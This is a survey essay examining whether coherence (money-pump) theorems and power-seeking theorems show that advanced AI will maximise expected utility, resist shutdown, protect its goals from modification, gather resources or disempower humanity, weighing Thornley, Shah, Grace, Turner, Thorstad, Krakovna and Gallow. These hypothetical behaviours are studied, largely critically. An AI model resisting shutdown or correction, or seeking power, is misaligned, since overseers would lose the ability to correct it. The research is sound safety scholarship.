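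Cyclic preferences alone don't guarantee this loss. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and the trader leaves as soon as the agent refuses one. The agent can work backwards from the last trade, which it knows it will accept if it holds the cherry. So when the trader offers the cherry, the agent is choosing between a banana with one dollar gone and an apple with three dollars gone. It prefers the banana, so it refuses the cherry. It has paid one dollar to end up with a banana, and it prefers that to keeping the apple and the dollar.

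Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit agents that look ahead. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses them to defend all four axioms. Such arguments need premises about how agents plan as well as what they prefer.

### From money pumps to AI

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that advanced AI systems would try to approximate rational economic behaviour, and that almost all of them would therefore protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design. The paper cites an "expected utility" theorem from microeconomics, according to which a system can represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic,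 developed the idea in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He described a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to expected utility. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
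3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI as maximising expected utility.

Writers who accept the argument usually add that such a system would probably gather resources and resist being shut down.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't establish the first premise, because it isn't about losses. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical assessment of Omohundro's paper, also mistakenly credits the theorem with showing that other agents or the environment can exploit anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility. But it points out that this would not directly imply that an AI will become a maximiser.

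### What the cited theorems establish

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for a theorem that states the first premise. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), published under the name EJT, Thornley accepts every theorem that people usually cite for the premise but argues that none of them states it.

Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem are representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Savage's main innovation was to derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. These theorems identify which preferences we can describe as maximising expected utility, but do not show what happens to agents with other preferences.

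Dutch book arguments use guaranteed losses to constrain beliefs. Somebody who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. She would pay $1.20 for the two tickets and get a dollar back whatever the weather. The argument requires her probabilities to add up to 1, but it doesn't limit what she may want. Cox's theorem is also about degrees of belief.

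The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns an agent choosing a policy without knowing which of several circumstances it is in. Roughly, the agent's policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. However, the theorem assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences, so it does not apply to agents without them.

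The theorem also assumes, like Nash's, that agents can randomise. Suppose a coin is about to land, and you can bet on heads, bet on tails or pass. A correct bet wins $2 and a wrong one loses $1. Neither bet dominates passing, because each could lose. Yet passing never maximises expected winnings, because whatever probability you give to heads, one of the bets has an expected gain of at least 50 cents. Passing is therefore a counterexample to the theorem unless you may also choose your bet by tossing a coin of your own. Doing so gives an expected gain of 50 cents however the first coin lands, so it dominates passing.

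In a 2007 paper, Omohundro also tried to derive expected utility directly from a lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley objects that the derivation ignores completeness and continuity. It rules out circular preferences, then assumes that the remaining preferences rank all the options, which they need not do.

### A dispute about the name

Many commenters thought Thornley's title was wrong. They use "coherence theorem" loosely, for any theorem showing that an agent that follows certain principles must have a certain property, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem clearly fits that definition. One commenter compared the post to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's assumptions don't cover every voting system. Thornley answered that people can use the term as they like, but theorems of this looser kind don't supply the premise the argument needs.

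The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied with a small theorem of his own. It assumes a function that gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any state of the world to any other, where a negative amount means the agent would have to be paid. It also assumes that no sequence of moves returns the agent to its starting state with a net loss. If the agent would pay to move from state 1 to state 2, and from state 2 to state 3, then it would have to be paid to move from state 3 back to state 1. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump.

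This is a real theorem that derives a conclusion about an agent from the absence of money pumps. Thornley accepted it, but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. Shah noted that it also tacitly assumes completeness, because the function always returns an amount. Shah thought this omission was mostly harmless, since English summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions. Thornley thought it was serious, because the argument is largely meant to establish that an AI will have complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot assume them.

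### Preferences with gaps

Economists' reading of preference, on which preferring an option means choosing it, seems to make completeness automatic. Thornley replies that an agent can lack a strict preference in two ways, and that its choices can reveal which. Someone offered two pots of ten dollars each may pick either, but if a dollar is added to one, she will take that one, which shows that she was indifferent. If she is offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, she may again pick either, but she might still do so after a dollar is added to the egg. In that case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

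A money pump suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang is supposed to show that such gaps can lose an agent money. The options are the egg (A), the egg minus a dollar (A−), and the album (B). The agent strictly prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. A trader offers B in exchange for A, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− in exchange for B, and the agent may accept that too. It now has A−, although it could have kept A.

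The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't force it. The agent can avoid it by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. Once it has given up A for B, it refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between X and Y, and the policy forbids X because X is worse than A. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred X to Y. But then Y would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse than A and chosen A.

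The policy had to be changed to handle cases involving chance. Suppose an agent turns down $10 for a coin toss that pays $30 or nothing, loses, and is then offered $9. The original policy forbids the agent from taking the $9, because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down, even though the alternative is nothing. After a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which the agent has not learned the result of any gamble since turning down the earlier option.

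### Attempts to defend completeness

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. This assumes that an agent without a preference accepts every swap, but an agent following Thornley's policy would refuse some of them.

Gustafsson's more careful defence relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on options it has already passed up. So once the agent has given up A, it isn't irrational to take A− over B. But trading A for B and then B for A− is irrational as a whole, so the mistake must have been giving up A. From this, Gustafsson derives a rule for when an agent must keep what it has, and uses it to build a money pump that forces an agent with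 gaps in its preferences into a loss.

Thornley points out that Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. The AI argument therefore relies on a different principle, that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. A system that follows Thornley's policy doesn't ignore them. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

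Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences would have a reason to get rid of them. In their example, John and David share a pizza. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They receive random offers to change their topping, and either of them can veto a change. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

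They can do better with a contract. With some probability, John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and with some other probability, David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that they have anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less, which both like. If both give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with the same gaps would have a reason to modify itself in the same way.

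*Why Not Subagents?* also lists weaknesses in its argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and the argument assumes that they agree about which offers are likely. Thornley objects in a comment that the paper considers only one way of making decisions with incomplete preferences, in which the agent vetoes any trade that looks worse at that moment by any of its standards. An agent that planned ahead could accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without completing its preferences.

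*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns this idea into theorems. Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It rejects any plan that is strictly worse than another available plan, and if several remain, it avoids those that were strictly worse than another at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains this way, even under uncertainty. The first premise of the argument about AI is therefore false as a general claim, because this agent neither maximises expected utility nor pursues dominated strategies.

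A subtler objection is that such an agent might come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Each time it turns something down, it rules out some later choices, and after enough decisions its behaviour may no longer show any gaps in its preferences. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of decisions, but said that it could take a very long time or never happen. Petersen argues that an agent that knows what choices may lie ahead is only carrying out a plan it picked freely at the start. For agents that meet options they had never considered, Petersen proves limits on how many gaps can close, and some always remain.

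None of this shows that real AI systems will have gaps in their preferences. One critic challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem stupid. Another commenter suggested a system that doesn't compare everything because that would take too many resources, one that copies people's incomplete preferences, and one that does nothing when a situation is unlike its training. The answer matters for Thornley's proposal to train agents to have gaps so that they won't resist shutdown. He allows that there may be other reasons to expect ordinary training to produce expected-utility maximisers.

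### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales, in a 2023 article in *Philosophical Studies*, rejects the argument for other reasons. He suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model how an AI behaves, but he thinks nobody has defended the continuity axiom in this way. An agent that violates continuity might refuse to accept any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and also to avoid a 0.001% risk. This is not a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish, because the penny always reduces the risk.

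Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid every possible money pump. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, which includes making them hard to exploit, but a weakness that nobody exploits does no harm. Obeying the axioms also doesn't protect a system against fraud, threats or a rival who understands the stock market better, and effort spent on consistency could go into understanding the market instead. Exact maximisation is also intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail.

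Organisations can succeed without consistent preferences. Suppose three board members vote on options X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board's preferences are cyclic even though each member's are transitive. Companies face fierce competition, and many of their boards still vote by majority. Bales admits that this example is only suggestive, since a board is not an AI, but it does show that competition doesn't always remove cycles.

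Bales thinks weaker versions of the argument might still hold. We could drop continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. We could also predict that development will push AI systems towards approximately maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often face and in which exploitation is a real danger. He recommends using the expected utility model alongside others, such as game theory and less formal accounts of goals.

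### A robot that only twitches

Bales's last objection is that we would learn nothing about an AI's behaviour from knowing that it acts as if it maximises expected utility. Shah had made this point in 2018. Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches at random times set by its program. We can assign a utility of 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot does exactly what its program dictates, and 0 to every other history. The robot is certain to get 1, the highest possible utility, so it maximises expected utility. The same construction works for any behaviour.

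A robot whose utility was the number of times it twitched in its lifetime would have a reason to repair itself, secure a power supply and stop people from switching it off, which could make it dangerous. Shah's robot also maximises expected utility, but it has no reason to do these things, because a history in which it breaks and lies still also has a utility of 1.

The money pump disappears in the same way. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer isn't worried, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. Our fruit trader's victim might likewise have wanted an afternoon of trading fruit. We can only say it lost three dollars for nothing if we assume it cared about which fruit and how much money it ended up with.

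The claim has content only if we restrict what counts as an outcome. Suppose that utility can depend only on the state of the world at some later time, not on how the world got there. This rules out preferring a particular sequence of twitches or trades for its own sake. But the agent could still be indifferent to everything, which would make any behaviour optimal, so we must also specify something it wants more of, such as money or energy. With both restrictions, the claim can be false. For example, the agent that bought back its own apple did not maximise expected utility, and neither does a robot that twitches beside a banknote it could pick up for free.

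These restrictions are a new bridge premise, and it isn't obviously true. People often care about how things happen, for example whether they won a game fairly. Yudkowsky has argued that training makes the premise true, because most reinforcement learning grades the results of an agent's actions and so weeds out agents that run in circles. A commenter agreed that this was a good argument but pointed out that it depends on how developers train AI, not on a coherence theorem. The commenter compared an AI that doesn't care about outcomes to teenagers in a pretend stock market who only want prices to hit funny numbers, and so would pass up easy profits. Someone else replied that the teenagers would soon run out of pretend money, and that traders who did want profits would then set the prices.

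### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks Shah's argument proves less than people assume. Even if a maximiser could behave in any way, some behaviours may be much more likely than others. Conflicting preferences can also produce behaviour that looks coherent from outside.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it has separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money it would rather keep. Both the program and its designers then have a reason to change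 it, and a less wasteful competitor might replace it.

Grace guesses that such changes usually make a system more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. A creature that trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on always trading it for twelve than to come to prefer some complicated sequence of trades. It would then want much the same things as before and pursue them with less waste.

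This is a claim about tendencies, and Grace acknowledges its limits. Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, as their answers to Allais's problem show, and it may not apply at all to a system that has habits of behaviour but nothing resembling preferences. Her argument is more plausible than the original one because it doesn't use a theorem in place of evidence, but that also means we would need evidence about particular systems to know how much weight to give it.

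*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, another reply to Shah, argues that if it is a good idea to model a system as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. Every object maximises some utility function, but describing it that way isn't always useful. The description doesn't help us predict the twitching robot, because we have to know when the robot will twitch before we can write down its utility function. Modelling a strong chess program as trying to win helps us predict the result of a game, even if we can't predict the program's moves.

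### Having a utility function inside

The theorem only supports the claim that an agent acts *as if* it had a utility function, which leaves open how the agent chooses its actions. For example, the can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's textbook could be built in two ways. One version looks up its action in a two-row table, where the entry for a low battery is "recharge". The other stores the rewards and probabilities and calculates the best action each time. If searching on a low battery strands the robot half the time, the second version also calculates that recharging is best. The two robots then behave identically, and both act as if they maximise expected reward.

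If an engineer changes the stored reward for being stranded from −3 to −1, the expected reward from a search on a low battery rises from −0.5 to 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the calculating robot may start searching. The robot with the table stores no such number, so it keeps recharging.

Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification makes most sense for a system that, like the calculating robot, contains a utility function to protect. Shah expects that a system with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function that somebody can write down is probably fairly simple. This reason concerns how the system works and doesn't come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Behavioural tests alone wouldn't show whether a system contains an explicit utility function. Researchers can measure how consistent a language model's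 choices are, but either kind of robot could make perfectly consistent choices.

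## Do power-seeking theorems show that trained AI will seek power?

Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to protect themselves and gather resources almost whatever their goals were. This is an example of what philosophers now call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Expected-utility theorems cannot establish it, because they allow any goals, including those of a robot that only twitches. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead proved that in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Most of the debate since then has been about whether we can learn anything from this result about the systems that people train.

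### A robot at a fork

Suppose a robot is standing in a hallway. It can press its own off switch, and then it stays off for good, or it can go through a door. Behind the door it chooses between a library and a workshop, and it stays for good in whichever it picks. We know all this about the building, but we don't know the robot's reward function. Suppose also that the robot is so patient that only the reward of its final state matters, and that the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possible orders:

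| Off | Library | Workshop | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Door |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Door |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Door |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Door |

Pressing the switch is optimal for two of the six reward functions, and going through the door is optimal for the other four, because two of the three places where the 3 can be are behind the door. This result doesn't depend on the robot wanting to survive.

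Turner and colleagues make the same point about the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

### Power as an average

Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over reward functions. Let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a reward *k* steps in the future counts for γ<sup>k</sup> times its face value. Let *V*<sub>R</sub>(*s*) be the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can earn from state *s* when the reward function is *R*. Then

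Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*<sub>R</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where E is an average over reward functions, weighted by how likely we think each one is. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and has no control over that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step. Without it, power would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

For example, let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the off state has reward *r*, a robot that is off collects *r* + γ*r* + γ²*r* + …, which equals *r*/(1 − γ). Subtracting *r* leaves γ*r*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *r*. Since *r* averages 1/2, the off state has a power of 1/2. Just behind the door, the robot can pick the better of two rooms. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the power there is 2/3. With *n* rooms, it would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

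These figures depend on what we believe about the rewards. If we were certain that the robot got 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the off state would have a power of 1 and the state behind the door would have a power of 0.

The definition also assumes that the agent acts optimally. A person choosing lottery numbers has some choice that would win, so by this formula she has the power to win the lottery. An appendix to the paper addresses this by replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about. Under this revised definition, an agent that acts at random in an environment with five final states has a power of 1/2. If it learns how to reach three of the states, its power rises to 3/4, and if it learns how to reach all five, it rises to 5/6.

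If we apply McDermott's renaming test and call this quantity "average best score", which is just as accurate, nobody would mistake it for power over people.

### What "most" means

Because the averages depend heavily on our beliefs, Turner and colleagues state their main results as a count. A reward function's orbit is the collection of reward functions we get by reassigning its numbers to the states in every possible way. The table above is an orbit if we consider only the three final states. "Most reward functions favour the door" means that in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the door as strictly favour the switch. The definition treats probability distributions over reward functions in the same way.

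This "most" is weaker than the everyday word. An exact tie satisfies it, although the theorems give further conditions under which the door must have a strict majority in some orbits. Every permutation also counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to build or train an agent with that reward function. According to a footnote in the paper, some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

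### The symmetry condition

The main idea of the proof is to pair up reward functions. If a reward function makes "off" the best outcome, swapping its numbers for "off" and "library" gives one that makes "library" the best outcome, so the door is optimal. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so the door is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the switch. Swapping "off" with "workshop" gives a second, separate set of reward functions for which the door is optimal, which is why the table has twice as many for the door as for the switch.

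The swap works because staying in the library for ever differs from staying off for ever only in its label. In the paper's terms, the options behind the door "contain a copy" of the options after pressing the switch, which means that if some pairs of states trade places, everything the robot could do after pressing the switch becomes something it could do behind the door.

The general theorem is about agents that maximise their long-run average reward. It replaces final states with long-run patterns of visits, such as alternating between two rooms. Suppose one group of patterns contains a copy of another group, and no other useful pattern passes through the same states. The theorem then implies that, for most reward functions, the optimal pattern is at least as likely to be in the larger group. Such agents therefore tend not to end up staying in any given state, and designers often represent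 shutdown as a state the agent stays in.

The copy has to be exact. Suppose that whichever room the robot aims for, it ends up in the other one 10% of the time. Let the three rewards be 10, 9.5 and 0. If "off" has the 10, pressing the switch is optimal. If "off" has the 9.5, aiming for the room with the 10 gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the switch is still better. The door is optimal only when "off" has the 0. Shutdown is therefore optimal in four of the six permutations. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the door would still be optimal in four of the six, so the count depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. The theorem doesn't apply here because staying off guarantees the robot's final state, and no option behind the door does, so none of them is an exact copy of staying off.

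### Corrections and complaints about the mathematics

Turner (2019), *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, corrects the early work. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy had noticed a problem with how Turner interpreted one of the theorems. The theorem compares the power that two sets of possible futures contribute to a state. If one set contributes 2*K* times as much as another, it must be at least *K* times as likely to contain the optimal future. But calculating a set's contribution already requires knowing how likely it is to contain the optimal future. Turner conceded that the result was "a bit tautological" and softened the claims, but said that none of the proofs were known to be incorrect.

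The correction includes an example in which the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or to college. Trade school therefore keeps all three careers open, and with independent uniform rewards it has a power of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for college. But in two cases out of three, her favourite career is one of the two that college leads to, and then she should go straight to college.

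In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues use the same structure to prove that an action can lead to more power and still be less likely to be optimal. The paper's main theorem avoids the circularity of the early result because its condition concerns the structure of the environment, which we can check without knowing what is optimal. The theorem is still narrower than the paper's title, because it shows that optimal policies tend to seek power only at a fork where each path leads to a separate set of futures, as in our hallway. They need not do so elsewhere.

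The paper's definitions allow stochastic environments, in which chance affects what happens next, and the long-run patterns in its main theorem include cycles of any length, in which an agent returns to states it has already visited. A commenter in the online debate complained about both. The complaint is mistaken if it means that the published theorems don't cover these cases, but it has some merit as a complaint about how often the theorems apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make the symmetry condition hard to satisfy, as the robot with bad steering shows. They also say that the symmetries needed for agents that discount the future are hard to satisfy.

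Cycles also limit the conclusion, because the main theorem is about where agents end up and may not determine their first step. If a robot can idle in the middle of a room and leave at any time, the theorem implies that it tends not to idle there forever, but not that it avoids the spot. Shutdown is different only because a robot that enters it can't leave.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

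The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes how people use these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Both papers address the argument that advanced AI may permanently disempower humanity because it seeks power. Thorstad thinks this argument needs the very strong premise that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would be catastrophic for humanity if they succeeded.

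The theorem has a much weaker conclusion, and Thorstad calls the move from it to the stronger claim "premise shifting". Our robot avoids its off switch by walking into a library, which takes nothing from anyone. An agent can also find something useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter to him too. The formal definition of power applies equally to kind and cruel agents. An agent that wants only to save whales, for example, does better on the whole from a state with more options.

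Turner and colleagues don't claim to have closed this gap. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but write that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers others. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, so the objection applies to people who cite the theorem as proof that they will.

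The theorem is still relevant to safety, since a tendency to avoid shutdown would matter even in an AI with modest ambitions. Thorstad accepts that shutdown avoidance belongs in the argument, but at a later step. It would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but we would still need a reason to think an AI would try.

Thorstad's 2024 paper makes a related complaint about an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. They describe a universe divided into regions, each containing a number of bits. The agent wants bits to be 1s, and gives more weight to some regions than to others. It can gain energy by permanently scrambling a 1, or spend energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It therefore scrambles bits in regions with little weight and uses the energy to create 1s in regions with more weight. This harms people if they live in a region with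 little weight. But somebody has to choose the weights, and if the designers gave the human region the highest one, the same theorem would imply that resources flow towards people. The model leaves out the people who decide what the agent wants, a fault Thorstad calls "designer neutrality".

Thorstad also objects that these models treat an AI as clever enough to overpower humanity yet too simple to understand why it shouldn't. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad tells an older language model, GPT-4o, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim is to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asks whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a model can recognise a moral objection, but much weaker evidence about how a system would act on its own over a long task, because a system can describe the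 right action without taking it.

### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad's "threat durability" objection is that a serious threat should not have an easy fix, but the theorem's own logic suggests one. The fix is to give the robot in the hallway a third option, a place called Dreamland that it can enter but never leave. In Thorstad's version, Dreamland is a large network of states, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep, and the agent can step from any state to any other.

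In a simpler version, ten harmless final states in Dreamland replace the off switch, and the library and the workshop stay behind the door. Twelve different rewards can be assigned to these twelve final states in 479,001,600 ways. Each state gets the highest reward equally often, so entering Dreamland is optimal in ten-twelfths of these assignments, or 399,168,000.

If counting states in this way predicts behaviour, we can make AI safe just by giving it access to a large set of harmless states. If it doesn't, because a sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them about equally, then we should not have used a count to predict that agents would avoid shutdown, since the one off state could just as well have been ten nearly identical ones. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this second answer.

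The count depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose we describe the library as a hundred separate desks. With ten states in Dreamland and one in the workshop, there are now 111 final states, and Dreamland holds the best one only 9% of the time, even though neither the building nor the robot has changed. The theorem is correct for both descriptions, but to predict the robot's behavior from either one, we would need a reason to think its goals distinguish between desks as sharply as between a library and a workshop. That assumption is part of the bridge premise, and the proof doesn't support it.

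### Permuted goals and actual agents

Thorstad's remaining objection, from 2026, is that it is unclear how permutations of an agent's values bear on its behaviour, since an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad supposes that the worry must be about luck. On this reading, if most permutations of an agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, then an agent that accepts shutdown came close to having worse values, and other agents trained in similar ways may end up with them.

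Thorstad answers with an analogy. When an old lady wants to cross the road, Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping her and −100 to robbing her. Swapping these values would describe someone who prefers to rob her, but a slightly different upbringing would not have swapped them. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the four values have 24 permutations, and 18 of them make some crime the best choice, but this does not show that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal.

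Suppose our robot's training makes each of the two reward functions that favour the switch ten times as likely as each of the four that favour the door. The robot will press the switch with probability 20/24, or 5/6, although four of the six permutations still favour the door. The theorem is compatible with either outcome, so we need information about the training to know which to expect.

Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This is a plausible claim about engineering, but a count of permutations is poor evidence for it.

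### Agents that need not be optimal

The 2021 theorem is about optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a setting leads it to choose A, we can permute that setting so that it chooses B. If *n* different permutations always switch the choice in this way and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit (the set of all permuted versions of one setting), at least *n* times as many settings lead the procedure to choose B as A.

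The proof uses the same pairing argument, with *n* partners for each setting instead of one. Optimal agents are retargetable, but so are a simple learning program that tries actions at random for a while and then repeats the one that seemed best, and a program that ignores its reward function and picks a final state at random. In the hallway, the program that picks at random would end up behind the door two times out of three, so it would count as tending to seek power even though it has no goals. The theorem therefore covers many more systems than the original did, but we learn even less from it about their motives. It doesn't apply to a program that always presses the switch, because that program is not retargetable.

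Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. Suppose a player can get a key in the first room but has to explore further to find a sword. A capable learning algorithm will stay in the first room if keys are worth more and leave if swords are worth more, so swapping the two rewards changes what it does. An early algorithm called DQN could not get out of the first room, so no reward function could make it leave.

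This is a good reason to expect the assumption to hold more often as AI improves, because people want systems they can direct towards many tasks. But if people can direct a system towards anything, they can also direct it towards accepting shutdown. The theorem is a count over settings, and people choose which settings to use. Turner and Tadepalli themselves list cases in which the results would not be worrying, including one in which the AI shares human interests.

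### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to add training to the formal model. A trained agent may not pursue the reward its designers used. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same rewards during training, so the rewards did not determine which goal the agent learned.

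Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a reward function drawn at random from all those that make its training behaviour optimal. They then put the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and let it choose whether to shut down. Shuffling the rewards of states that never came up in training doesn't change how well a reward function fits the training behaviour, so the pairing argument works here too.

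The theorem depends on the number *n* of states that the agent could reach and then revisit often enough. A goal that makes shutdown optimal must give the off state a higher reward than each of these *n* states. Swapping the off state's reward with that of any one of them gives a goal that makes shutdown worse than staying on, so at least *n* times as many goals favour staying on as favour shutdown. With ten such states, and excluding ties, at least ten out of every eleven goals favour staying on.

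Some of the assumptions make this result easier to get. An agent that shuts down collects the reward of the off state only once, whereas an agent that stays on can collect other rewards repeatedly. Rewards also can't be negative. If the agent lost a point at every step it stayed on, it would do best to be shut down as soon as possible. The model has finitely many states, and the agent must give heavy weight to rewards in the distant future. Krakovna and Kramar list these simplifications and ask for research into how likely they are to hold. The most doubtful is that training picks at random among the goals that fit. The CoinRun agent ran to the place where the coin had always been rather than to a random spot, which suggests that training favours some of the goals that fit over others.

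### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown, and models Sia's choices without using Markov decision processes. Gallow assigns a random utility to every way the world could turn out and assumes that Sia maximises expected utility. A choice among *n* options is convergent in a weak sense if Sia is more likely to make it than chance, meaning with a probability above 1/*n*.

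Gallow finds that even when Sia's desires are random, she is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her desires as they are, and making choices that give her more choices later. To illustrate the first bias, suppose Sia can have tea, coffee or a coin toss between them. The expected utility of the toss is halfway between those of the other two, so the toss is never strictly best. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

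Gallow does not find a bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. The usefulness of these things does not show that an agent will pursue them, though people often infer that it does. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire a factory would delay the milk.

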